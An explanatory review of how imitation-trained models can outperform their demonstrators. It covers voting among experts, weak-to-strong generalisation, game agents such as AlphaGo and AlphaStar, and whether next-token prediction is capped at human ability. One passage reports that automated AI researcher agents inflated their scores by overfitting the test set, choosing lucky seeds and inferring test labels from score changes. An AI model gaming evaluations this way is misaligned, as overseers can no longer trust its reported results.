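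Researchers have distinguished three ways a model can outperform the people it imitates. One is skill denoising, in which voting removes scattered errors. In one test, each of 100 experts was right about only 20% of the facts. The model answered more than 80% correctly when it always gave its most likely answer, but close to 20% when it sampled at temperature 1. Voting works even with such weak experts because about 20 of them agree on the true answer to a typical question, while the other 80 spread their votes over many false ones.

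Skill selection depends on who writes about what. Imagine a lawyer and a cryptographer who each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If they write equally about both, a model sampling at temperature 1 also scores 60%. But if each devotes 80% of their writing to their own field, then 80% of the text about law comes from the lawyer, and the model scores

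0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

in both fields. It beats both people without any change in temperature. The averaging result does not forbid this, because it assumes that every input is equally likely to come from any demonstrator. The lawyer is still better than the model at law, so a model can transcend everyone on the whole test and be worse than somebody on every question in it.

Abreu and colleagues give a condition that must hold for this to work with two experts, a and b. Write rₐ(x) and r_b(x) for their expected rewards on input x, and gₐ(x) and g_b(x) for the probabilities that text about x comes from each of them. The model, sampling at temperature 1, beats a only if the average of g_b(r_b − rₐ) over the test is positive, and it beats b only if the average of gₐ(rₐ − r_b) is positive. Adding the two gives

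E[(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) (gₐ(x) − g_b(x))] > 0

In words, people have to write more where they are better than the other expert. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the lawyer were better at both subjects and wrote most of the text about both, the expression would be positive, but mixing in the cryptographer's answers would make the model worse than the lawyer.

In the experiment on selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in some of 5,000 subject areas. With enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model answered almost everything correctly. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they did not understand. Real writers keep to what they know less reliably than these experts, since people with a strong misconception may write about it at length.

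A model can also select among people if its input specifies whom to imitate. Maia-2 takes a player's rating as an input, and *Playing Dumb* (2026) examined its internal activations when the rating is low. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts from these activations with an average accuracy of 96%, which hardly varied with the rating. Apparently the network keeps its knowledge of chess while imitating people who lack it. Setting a higher rating can bring more of that knowledge into its play, but this is not evidence that the network has more chess knowledge than its best demonstrators.

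### Putting together what no single person knew

The third route, skill generalisation, applies to questions that none of the experts could answer. Suppose one expert knows who directed a film and another knows where that director was born. A model trained on both might be able to give the birthplace of the film's director.

Abreu and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the separate facts, along with 80,000 examples of two-step facts that lay within a single expert's field. It learned nearly all the separate facts. On two-step questions that combined facts from different experts' fields, it got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing a common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the separate facts in more varied ways raised its accuracy to 37%.

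Letting the model write down the intermediate step helped much more, raising its score past 60%. Once it has written the director's name, each remaining step is something one of the experts knew, so the problem becomes one of selection. A person who had read everything the experts wrote could answer these questions too. The result therefore shows that the model outperformed each expert, but not that it could outperform what the experts could work out by talking to each other.

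### Mistakes that everyone makes

All the voting results depend on people making different mistakes. Suppose 101 players each find the best move with a probability of 75% in four-fifths of positions, and never find it in the remaining fifth because they all make the same mistake. Each player is still right 60% of the time, as in the earlier example, but the vote is now right only 80% of the time, and adding a thousand players who make that same mistake would not help.

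Badanin saw this with a different model, which describes playing styles in words. A small language model learned to reproduce descriptions written by a larger one. Because it always gave its most probable description, it agreed with the larger model's typical output slightly better than a second sample from the larger model did. But 4.5% of its descriptions contradicted what happened on the board, almost the same share as the larger model's 4.7%. Choosing the most probable description had removed random variation but not systematic errors. (A student can sometimes beat a weak teacher for other reasons, such as knowledge from earlier training.) Badanin then used an automatic check against the game records to remove the training examples that contained a contradiction, a fifth of the total, and the error rate fell to 0.5%. The improvement came from checking against the records, which added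 information that choosing the most probable description could not.

When many but not all demonstrators make the same mistake, it helps to know who made it. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning from demonstrators of unknown and differing skill. The method trains a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced each action. It groups actions that come disproportionately from the same few people, and alternates between estimating how good each action is and how skilled each person is. It then trains a policy by reinforcement learning, using each action's estimated quality as the reward.

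In simulated control tasks where only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal, this method worked about as well as methods that learned from the optimal part alone. An ordinary vote would probably have chosen the bad behaviour because it was far more common. But the method goes beyond imitation, and it still needs at least one answer from an expert, because the demonstrations can show that there are two kinds of behaviour without showing which is good.

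In these tasks, too, the optimal behaviour was somewhere in the data. The same is true of voting in the idealised theory, where the most probable move in a position is always one that some demonstrator sometimes plays there. A model can choose the best of the demonstrators' moves at every turn, and so play a whole game that none of them could have played, but it does not add moves of its own. Real networks can depart from this a little, because almost every chess game is unique after about move 15 and the network has to estimate how people would have voted. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless state that their results are no evidence of "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising", and Abreu and colleagues say that their three routes do not cover the discovery of new skills.

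## Can a strong model outdo a weaker teacher it is trained to copy?

Voting among demonstrators works only if their mistakes differ, so it cannot remove a mistake that a single teacher makes every time. A model may still avoid that mistake if it learned the correct distinction in earlier training. Suppose a child sorts photographs into birds and other animals, and always puts penguins with the other animals. An adult who sees a few of the photographs and has to continue the sorting will probably guess that the rule is "birds" and get the penguins right. The adult already knew what birds are and used the child's piles only to work out the task. After thousands of photographs, though, the adult might notice the penguins and learn the rule "what this child calls a bird", which reproduces the child's sorting exactly.

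Weak-to-strong generalisation means that a capable model trained on a weaker teacher's labels performs better than the teacher, as the adult does at first.

### The 2023 experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They could not test that directly, so they put a small model in the place of the human:

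1. Fine-tune a small model on half of a dataset, using the correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Let it label the other half, and fine-tune a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score, the strong ceiling, estimates how well the large model can do the task.

The result is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

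PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if every label had been correct. In one test, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which got 56.6% of photographs right. The student was a newer network that had learned from unlabelled images. It scored 64.2% after training on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% after training on correct ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 41.5%. A weaker student had a higher PGR, 57.8%, but scored only 60.7%, because it reached just 63.7% even with correct labels. PGR therefore measures how much of its own possible improvement a student achieves, and even a PGR of 1 would not show that the model is better than people.

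The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. Twenty-two of the tasks were language datasets with yes-or-no answers, on subjects such as ethics and common sense. The other two were finding the first move in chess puzzles and predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is the job of a reward model.

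| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets | Over 20% with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A "confidence loss" |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | A chain of supervisors of increasing size |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the replies |

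In experiments by Burns and colleagues, students beat their weaker supervisors in almost every setting, but they often recovered little of the performance gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. On the language datasets, the share of this gap recovered (PGR) rose with the size of the student. In chess it fell, and some students of very weak supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model without any fine-tuning. These models had been trained on games by players rated 1800 and above during pretraining, so training on a weak supervisor's answers could apparently hide ability they already had. Burns and colleagues left open why the results were so much worse for reward modelling than for the language tasks.

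### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss changes what the student is trained to predict. Instead of the supervisor's label alone, the target becomes a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 40% chance of being true, while the student predicts "true". If the student's prediction has weight α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training pushes the student towards its own prediction. The weight α starts at zero so that the student first learns the task from the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%.

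The method did slightly worse than plain training when the student was small. Because half of the answers in these datasets are "yes", it also sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch rounds to 1, which makes it hard to apply to tasks with many possible answers. A student that trains partly on its own answers is no longer simply imitating its teacher, so the 80% is weaker evidence about imitation than the 25% is.

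### Why the gain depends on disagreement

If the student fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly, it would have the same accuracy as the supervisor and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero. The student can therefore do better only if it gives different answers from the supervisor, mostly where the supervisor is wrong.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, made this precise for models that predict numbers. They call the student's average squared distance from its teacher the misfit, and prove that

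student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where both errors are average squared distances from the truth. Suppose that the teacher's errors have two uncorrelated parts, with average squares of 9 and 16, and that the student can represent the first part but not the second. The teacher's error is 9 + 16 = 25. The student gets as close to the teacher as it can, which means copying the first part and missing the second. Its misfit is 16 and its own error is 9. A student flexible enough to represent both parts would have a misfit of 0 and an error of 25.

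A large misfit, or disagreement with the teacher, does not by itself show that the student is better, since a student that answered at random would also have one. The proof assumes that the student finds the closest match to the teacher among the rules available to it, that the true rule is among them, and that a blend of any two available rules is also available. The last condition holds when training adjusts only the final linear layer of a network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification with the cross-entropy loss.

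This also means that the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. The teacher in the example above has an error of 25 but passes on only 9. A teacher with an error of 16 would be worse if the student could represent all of that error, because it would pass on all 16. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) develops this point for choosing among several weak supervisors.

Burns and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an experiment with science questions. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so that the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes, the student hardly improved on it. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Random mistakes have no pattern to learn, so they cancel out with enough data.

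When the student was far larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the correct labels often rose and then fell during training, sometimes within the first pass through the data. On the language datasets, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to PGR, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier theories by what keeps the student from absorbing the teacher's errors: a difference in capacity, stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage complicated fits), or early stopping.

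### What has changed since 2023

Much of the later research tries to identify which weak labels to trust. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports that discarding wrong labels can lower the quality of the student's training questions and make it worse at hard ones. Improving both the questions and the labels raised PGR in mathematics to as much as 100% for some models. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) emphasises checking whether the student can already answer a question before relying on the teacher.

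In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) described nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked on this problem by proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat replies people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

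One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the student's internal activity for a pattern that separates good replies from bad ones, and gave more weight to the teacher's labels that agreed with this pattern. It then rewarded the student for choosing the same reply when the order of the two replies was swapped. Like the confidence loss, this method treats the teacher's labels as evidence about the right answer and combines them with information already in the student.

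The 0.97 probably overstates the progress. The agents could submit unlimited predictions for scoring, which let them tune their methods to the test set, and some picked lucky random seeds or worked out test labels from changes in the score. Results on other tasks and on a larger model are a fairer test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, about double the human-tuned coding result. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models and used it to train Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

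By 2026, a strong model trained by a weaker teacher could reach nearly its full ability on some tasks, but nobody had shown a method that achieves this reliably on new tasks and larger models.

### When the student is the weaker model

Copying a stronger model might seem easier, since the labels are better. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations with ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the picture was different:

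| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model before imitation | 20 |
| After training on broad ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| After training on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

The copies learned mainly style from the broad conversations. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untrained model also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained copy 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to use that knowledge. That would explain the results in both directions: a strong student can do better than weak labels because it already has the knowledge, and a weak student cannot get it from a few thousand good answers on other subjects. Narrow imitation worked much better, so the limit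 applies to small-scale, broad copying and not to copying in general.

A better teacher can produce a worse student. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, studied agents that do computer work by typing commands. They trained students on solutions to the same tasks from four teachers, using 8,100 successful solutions from each. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four teachers on a standard benchmark, at 69.4%, but a 32-billion-parameter student trained on its solutions scored only 15.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 39.3%, and its student scored 20.6%.

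The likely reason is that DeepSeek inspected files and checked results more often, while Claude took shortcuts that a weaker model could not follow. A relevant inspection came before 13.4% of DeepSeek's actions and 2.5% of Claude's. When Yang and colleagues stopped the student from learning DeepSeek's targeted inspection steps, its score fell to 17.2%, compared with 19.1% when they left out the same number of random steps. This small difference gives the explanation some support. Every student still scored far below its teacher.

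In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), student models trained on the written reasoning of teachers up to four times smaller outperformed those teachers. The teacher's reasoning ability mattered more than its size or overall performance.

### Would it work with human teachers?

Some of this should also apply when the teachers are people. Human labels contain careless mistakes, which a student model can average out. People may also be able to show a capable model which task they want done, even if they do it badly themselves.

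Systematic human mistakes are a bigger problem. In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, perhaps because their earlier training had not prepared them to predict a small model's errors. But language models spend most of their training predicting what people write, so they may learn human errors very easily. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, so that the student could copy it just by reading. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. A real model would have to predict the human's answer instead of reading it, so the effect should be milder, but the drop suggests that the original results were too optimistic about human teachers.

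The students' pretraining data probably also included examples of people doing many of these tasks well, so the knowledge was fairly easy to bring out. Abilities that no human has demonstrated might be harder to bring out. The AlexNet experiment is mildly encouraging because its student was pretrained without labelled images, but people are still good at recognising objects in photographs.

People may also be able to label only the easier cases. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, the models did no better on puzzles rated above 2000 than they had without fine-tuning. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong in exactly its teacher's blind spots. If the teachers are human and nobody knows the correct answers, the strong model can't be compared with one trained on correct answers,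 and the failure could go unnoticed. As one check, Burns and colleagues proposed having third-graders supervise the strongest available models on questions that adults can mark.

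## How do imitation and reinforcement learning compare in games?

The rules of a game determine who wins, so researchers can measure improvement without a teacher's labels. They have trained similar networks by imitation and by reinforcement learning and rated both on the same scale, often alongside human players.

### Learning Go from people and from self-play

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained to predict human moves in the board game Go. The training data were 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games played on the KGS server by players ranked 6 to 9 dan (high amateur grades). On new positions, the network's top choice matched the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.

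The researchers then copied this network and continued training the copy by reinforcement learning. The copy played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and training made moves from won games more probable and moves from lost games less probable. After one day and 1.28 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

In these tests, the reinforcement-learning network sampled its moves from its own probabilities. If the imitator did too, some of the gain may have come from more consistent play, as with ChessFormer at low temperatures.

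Playing without search, the imitator reached 1517 on the paper's rating scale. Two commercial programs that had held the rank of 6 dan on KGS were rated about 1900, so the imitator was probably weaker than the weakest players it had learned from. Programs trained to imitate strong chess players also play worse than those players.

The full AlphaGo program also searched ahead, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none. The imitation network's move probabilities worked better in this search than those of the stronger network trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one.

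A closer comparison came in 2017, when Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained one network design in two ways. One network learned from the KGS games. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and repeated a loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move, it runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by the current network, and favours the moves that the simulations visited most.
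2. The network learns to predict both the search's choice of move and the winner of the game.
3. The new network takes over if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far.

Leaving out a small term that discourages large weights, the loss for each position is

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) ln p(a)

where z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of it, π(a) is the probability the search gives to move a, and p(a) is the network's own probability for that move. The second term is the same cross-entropy loss that imitation uses. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learned its moves by copying, but it copied a search that played better than the network guiding it, which is a form of amplification. When the network improved, the search improved with it. A collection of human games, by contrast, never gets any better.

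The self-taught player overtook the human-trained one within 24 hours, with both using search. When tested on professional games, however, it was worse at predicting people's moves:

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in forecasting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

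AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, yet it forecast the winners of professional games more accurately than the network trained on human games did. (The paper's main text has this the other way round, but these are the figures in its data table.)

Imitators that predict human moves more accurately also play better. In the 2016 experiments, an imitator that predicted 47.6% of human moves won 25% of its games against a reference network, and one that predicted 57.0% won 69%. But a player that improves on human moves has to choose different ones. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use, then later chose previously unknown variations over them. It also learned in a different order from people, learning "ladders", a capturing pattern that beginners learn early, only late in its training.

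AlphaGo Zero's larger network reached a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which began with imitation and then used the same kind of reinforcement learning, reached 4,858. Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games did not limit it to the level of the best humans once it could learn from results. AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11, but Master also relied on hand-designed inputs, so its human training data may not explain the whole difference.

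### Copying a superhuman chess engine

The human-trained Go network might have lost because supervised learning is a weak method or because people are weak teachers. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, also used supervised learning, but with a chess engine as the teacher. They took positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and had the engine, Stockfish 16, spend 0.05 seconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single processor about 24 years.

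A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict a chess engine's estimates of the chance of winning. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance, without searching any further. It reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level and about 1,200 points above the strongest Maia network, trained to imitate human players. Both networks learned by supervised training, so much of the difference presumably comes from imitating an engine rather than people, although the network trained on the engine's estimates was also much larger.

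The student remained weaker than its teacher. Against other programs on Lichess it was rated 2299, while Stockfish with the same 0.05 seconds per move was rated 2713. Under the usual rating formula, a player 414 points behind is expected to score about 8%. Ruoss and colleagues could not fully explain why the student did so much better against people, but chess masters who studied its games found occasional tactical mistakes that programs punish and people often miss. When all of the student's top five moves appeared to be winning, Stockfish helped by checking this and choosing among them.

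A smaller version of the network, trained to copy a strong teacher, was rated 2054 at ordinary chess but only 1539 when the pieces started in unfamiliar, shuffled positions.

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three things a network could learn from the same engine. They trained networks with 9 million parameters and had them play each other, setting the behaviour-cloning network's rating to zero.

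| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Relative rating, same number of games | Relative rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning after each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Chance of winning from each position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move (behaviour cloning) | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Part of the advantage of predicting every move's value comes from having more data, about 30 examples per position. But with equal numbers of examples, both kinds of value prediction still rate about 250 points above behaviour cloning, enough to score roughly 80% against it.

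The likely reason is that a label naming only the best move doesn't show how good the alternatives were. A move that is the only way to avoid losing is labelled the same way as one that is barely better than three others. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap, but they did not test this. Records of human play also omit how the player rated the other moves, so a model trained by behaviour cloning may learn less than the players know.

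More recent chess research uses both approaches. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes another search-free network, trained with Stockfish 17 as the teacher. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network that learned through self-play and search, and describes its play as grandmaster level even without search.

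Search still makes a large difference. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives engine ratings from April 2026 of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a different scale from Lichess ratings. The network that evaluates positions in Stockfish 16 learned from the estimates of an earlier version, which used chess rules of thumb written by people, so the leading engine is not a product of pure self-play.

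### Games where trial and error alone gets stuck

Even random play in Go ends with a winner, but in some other games a random player has almost nothing to learn from.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, a system that plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players manage an economy and command an army in real time. Players have about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. AlphaStar first learned to predict actions in recorded human games. It then trained by reinforcement learning against a "league" of past and present versions of itself, including some trained to find weaknesses in the others.

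The researchers entered it under anonymous accounts on the game's official matchmaking service, with limits on how fast it could act.

| Version | Share of ranked human players below it |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 84% |
| After 27 days of league training | 99.5% |
| After 44 days of league training | 99.8% |

The imitator played 30 games with each of StarCraft's three races, so these figures are approximate, but the improvement is large. The imitator was better than 84% of ranked players, but the people it copied may also have been better than most players, so it did not necessarily outperform them. The final version was better than 99.8% of ranked players, but this does not show that it could beat the best in the world, as AlphaGo Master did in Go.

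Human data remained important throughout AlphaStar's training. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse after switching to aircraft until it also learns to build and use them, which can take thousands of correct steps. Reinforcement learning therefore started from the imitator and penalised the agent for departing from the imitator's action probabilities. Some agents also received a reward for following strategies from human games.

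When Vinyals and colleagues tested these ingredients in shorter runs on one map, imitation did far better than reinforcement learning alone, and combining the two did better than either. Reinforcement learning without any human data reached a rating of 149, and imitation alone reached 936. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitator raised this only to 1,020, but adding the penalty took it to 1,400, and adding the human strategies took it to 1,540. Longer training might have helped the version without human data.

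Research on Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and building things, found a similar result. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a network on online videos, which show the screen but not the player's key presses. They first trained a separate network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, using 1,962 hours of play with recorded key presses. They used it to label about 70,000 hours of online video, then trained the main network on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

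In an hour of play, the second network built an average of 0.19 crafting tables, an early tool for making other things, while experienced players built 5.44. This is partly because the network was copying people who might have been exploring or fighting, and nobody could tell it to build a table. The count may therefore understate its ability to build them.

The researchers then gave it the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, with a reward for each item needed along the way. After further imitation of videos about the early game, the network practised for 1.3 million episodes, or more than 20 years of game time. Baker and colleagues compared it with experienced players who had the same goal:

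| Item obtained within ten minutes | Human players | Imitation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 57% | over 80% |
| Diamond | 15% | almost 20% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 12% | 2.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the network did better than the human players at the earlier items and worse at the last one. When it had only been trained to imitate the videos, it had never completed all the steps needed even to smelt iron.

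Reinforcement learning from a random start earned almost no reward, because collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row. If a random policy attacks half the time, it has about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of doing this on any one attempt. Starting from the imitator solved that problem, but the researchers still had to penalize the network for moving away from the imitator's policy. Without the penalty, the network got better at collecting wood but apparently lost later skills before it could use them.

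### When success depends on how people play

Self-play also suits two-player games such as Go and chess because one player's gain is the other's loss. In principle, such games have a strategy that guarantees the best result a player can force against any opponent, human or not. Games with more players lack this guarantee, because a strategy's success may depend on how the others tend to play.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and often depend on one another's support. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to imitate human players, using more than 150,000 games. Both this agent and a version trained further through self-play beat popular rule-based programs.

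*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. On many turns, DORA had more than 10²⁰ possible moves, and it found good ones partly by making small changes to moves that already looked promising. It became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy.

The seven-player results depended on which other agents were playing. When six copies of DORA played with one agent trained on human data, the human-data agent did extremely badly. When one DORA played with six human-data agents, DORA underperformed. Each kind of agent had apparently learned conventions that worked with its own kind but not with the other. When the same basic method started from a model trained on human games, it beat several earlier agents by a wide margin. The opponents in these tests were programs trained on human games, so the results are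 indirect evidence about playing with people.

A penalty for departing from human play can help here too. In a simple version, a policy π maximises

Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σₐ π(a) ln [π(a)/h(a)]

where Q(a) is the estimated score of action a, h(a) is the probability that an imitator of people gives it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy makes each π(a) proportional to h(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ). With λ = 0.1, three possible actions might come out like this:

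| Action | Human players choose it | Estimated score | New policy chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 70% | 0.40 | 24% |
| Less common | 29% | 0.60 | 72% |
| Very unusual | 1% | 0.65 | 4% |

Without the penalty, the policy would always take the very unusual action. With the penalty, it mostly takes a much better action that people also use. It gives up the unusual action's small estimated advantage, which may disappear if the other players do not understand the action.

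Jacob and colleagues applied a penalty of this kind to search in Diplomacy. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), the resulting agents were much stronger than pure imitators and predicted human moves at least as accurately. In Go, by contrast, stronger play had come with less accurate prediction of human moves. The Diplomacy result suggests that a system can sometimes play better than an imitator without becoming less like the people it learned from.

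### Robots and the cost of practice

Robots also benefit from practice, as the simulated humanoid in *FetchMan* did, but practice with real robots is slow and expensive, and the gains can be smaller. *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* (Mirchandani et al., 2024) studied robots that start from human demonstrations, practise by themselves and then learn from the data they collect. This data improved performance by about 10%, and collecting more human demonstrations often helped more. People also had to arrange for the robots to reset the scene and recognise success. The robots imitated their own attempts rather than using full reinforcement learning, so the study does not show how much a robot with a reliable reward could improve through practice.

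Most of these games, unlike most work, have a score that is exact and easy to compute. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and a program could determine the winner of each one from the rules. The Minecraft reward was less natural because people had to choose which items to count, but a computer could still check for them instantly. Even an exact score can mislead if the practice conditions are wrong, as DORA's results among unfamiliar players show.

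A company that wants to train a system to write business strategies has no score comparable to a game's. Profits might take years to arrive and would depend on much besides the strategy, and the company could not try a million strategies to see which ones fail. It could ask experts to rate the proposals instead, but the system would then learn to please the experts, who can be wrong.

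## Does learning to predict human text stop at human ability?

Text has no score like the ones in games. A base model learns only to predict the next token, and in most of its data a person chose that token. Even so, abilities that the human writers lacked can improve the model's predictions during training, though their benefit is more limited when the model generates text afterwards.

### Predicting an author and being one

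Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting what someone writes can take more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers and then the primes themselves. The person who made the list started with the primes and multiplied them, but a model reading from left to right gets 8,633 first and has to predict 89 and 97. If the model has learned only that some two-digit prime comes next, and spreads its probability evenly over all 21 of them, it adds ln 21, about 3.04, to the loss at that point, while a model that can factor the number adds almost nothing. A computer can multiply primes several hundred digits long in an instant, but factoring the product is so hard that much of modern encryption has relied on that difficulty.

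Hash functions are a similar example. They turn a text into a short scrambled code that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. Anyone can therefore make a page that lists codes followed by the original texts, but predicting the texts from the codes would require breaking the function.

Ordinary writing can also be harder to predict than to write. Scientists write a results section after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results without running it. An author may polish a paragraph for hours, while the model gets one pass through its layers for each token. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) retells an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors write case histories of a new disease that none of them understands. The doctors only have to record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever, but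 a model needs something like a theory of the disease to predict the fever reliably.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* uses chess as an example. If the internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a model that plays at Stockfish's level will predict them better than one that plays at a human level. This is true even if people uploaded the games, because the engine chose the moves. More generally, what people write depends on the world they write about, and a model can lower its loss by learning about that world.

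This is consistent with the earlier proof that the loss is lowest for a perfect copy of the demonstrator. Whoever wrote the list of primes knew them before writing down the product, but the model doesn't, so copying the text perfectly requires an ability the writer never used, which is factoring the product. The primes can be worked out from the product, which the model sees, whereas no amount of computation could recover the sirens the driver heard from the camera images given to the copy.

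Yudkowsky went further and called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, agreed that prediction does not stop at human level but thought this comparison was invalid. Human brains also learn partly by predicting upcoming sensory input. Doing that perfectly would also require understanding everything that affects what a person sees and hears, including the particle collisions that physicists study. Comparing actual performance does not show which task is harder either, because people fail at GPT-4's task and GPT-4 fails at theirs. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the narrower claim that "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task".

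Kulveit also objects that a hard task does not by itself produce an able system. Offering someone a million dollars to prove a famous conjecture in five minutes does not make them smarter. Brains and networks both have limited resources, and they use them where they improve prediction most. The most efficient way to predict a person's systematic mistakes may be to reproduce the thinking that causes them, and their random mistakes may not be worth predicting. One commenter answered that training changes a network after each failed prediction, whereas nobody directly modifies a person's brain after a wrong guess.

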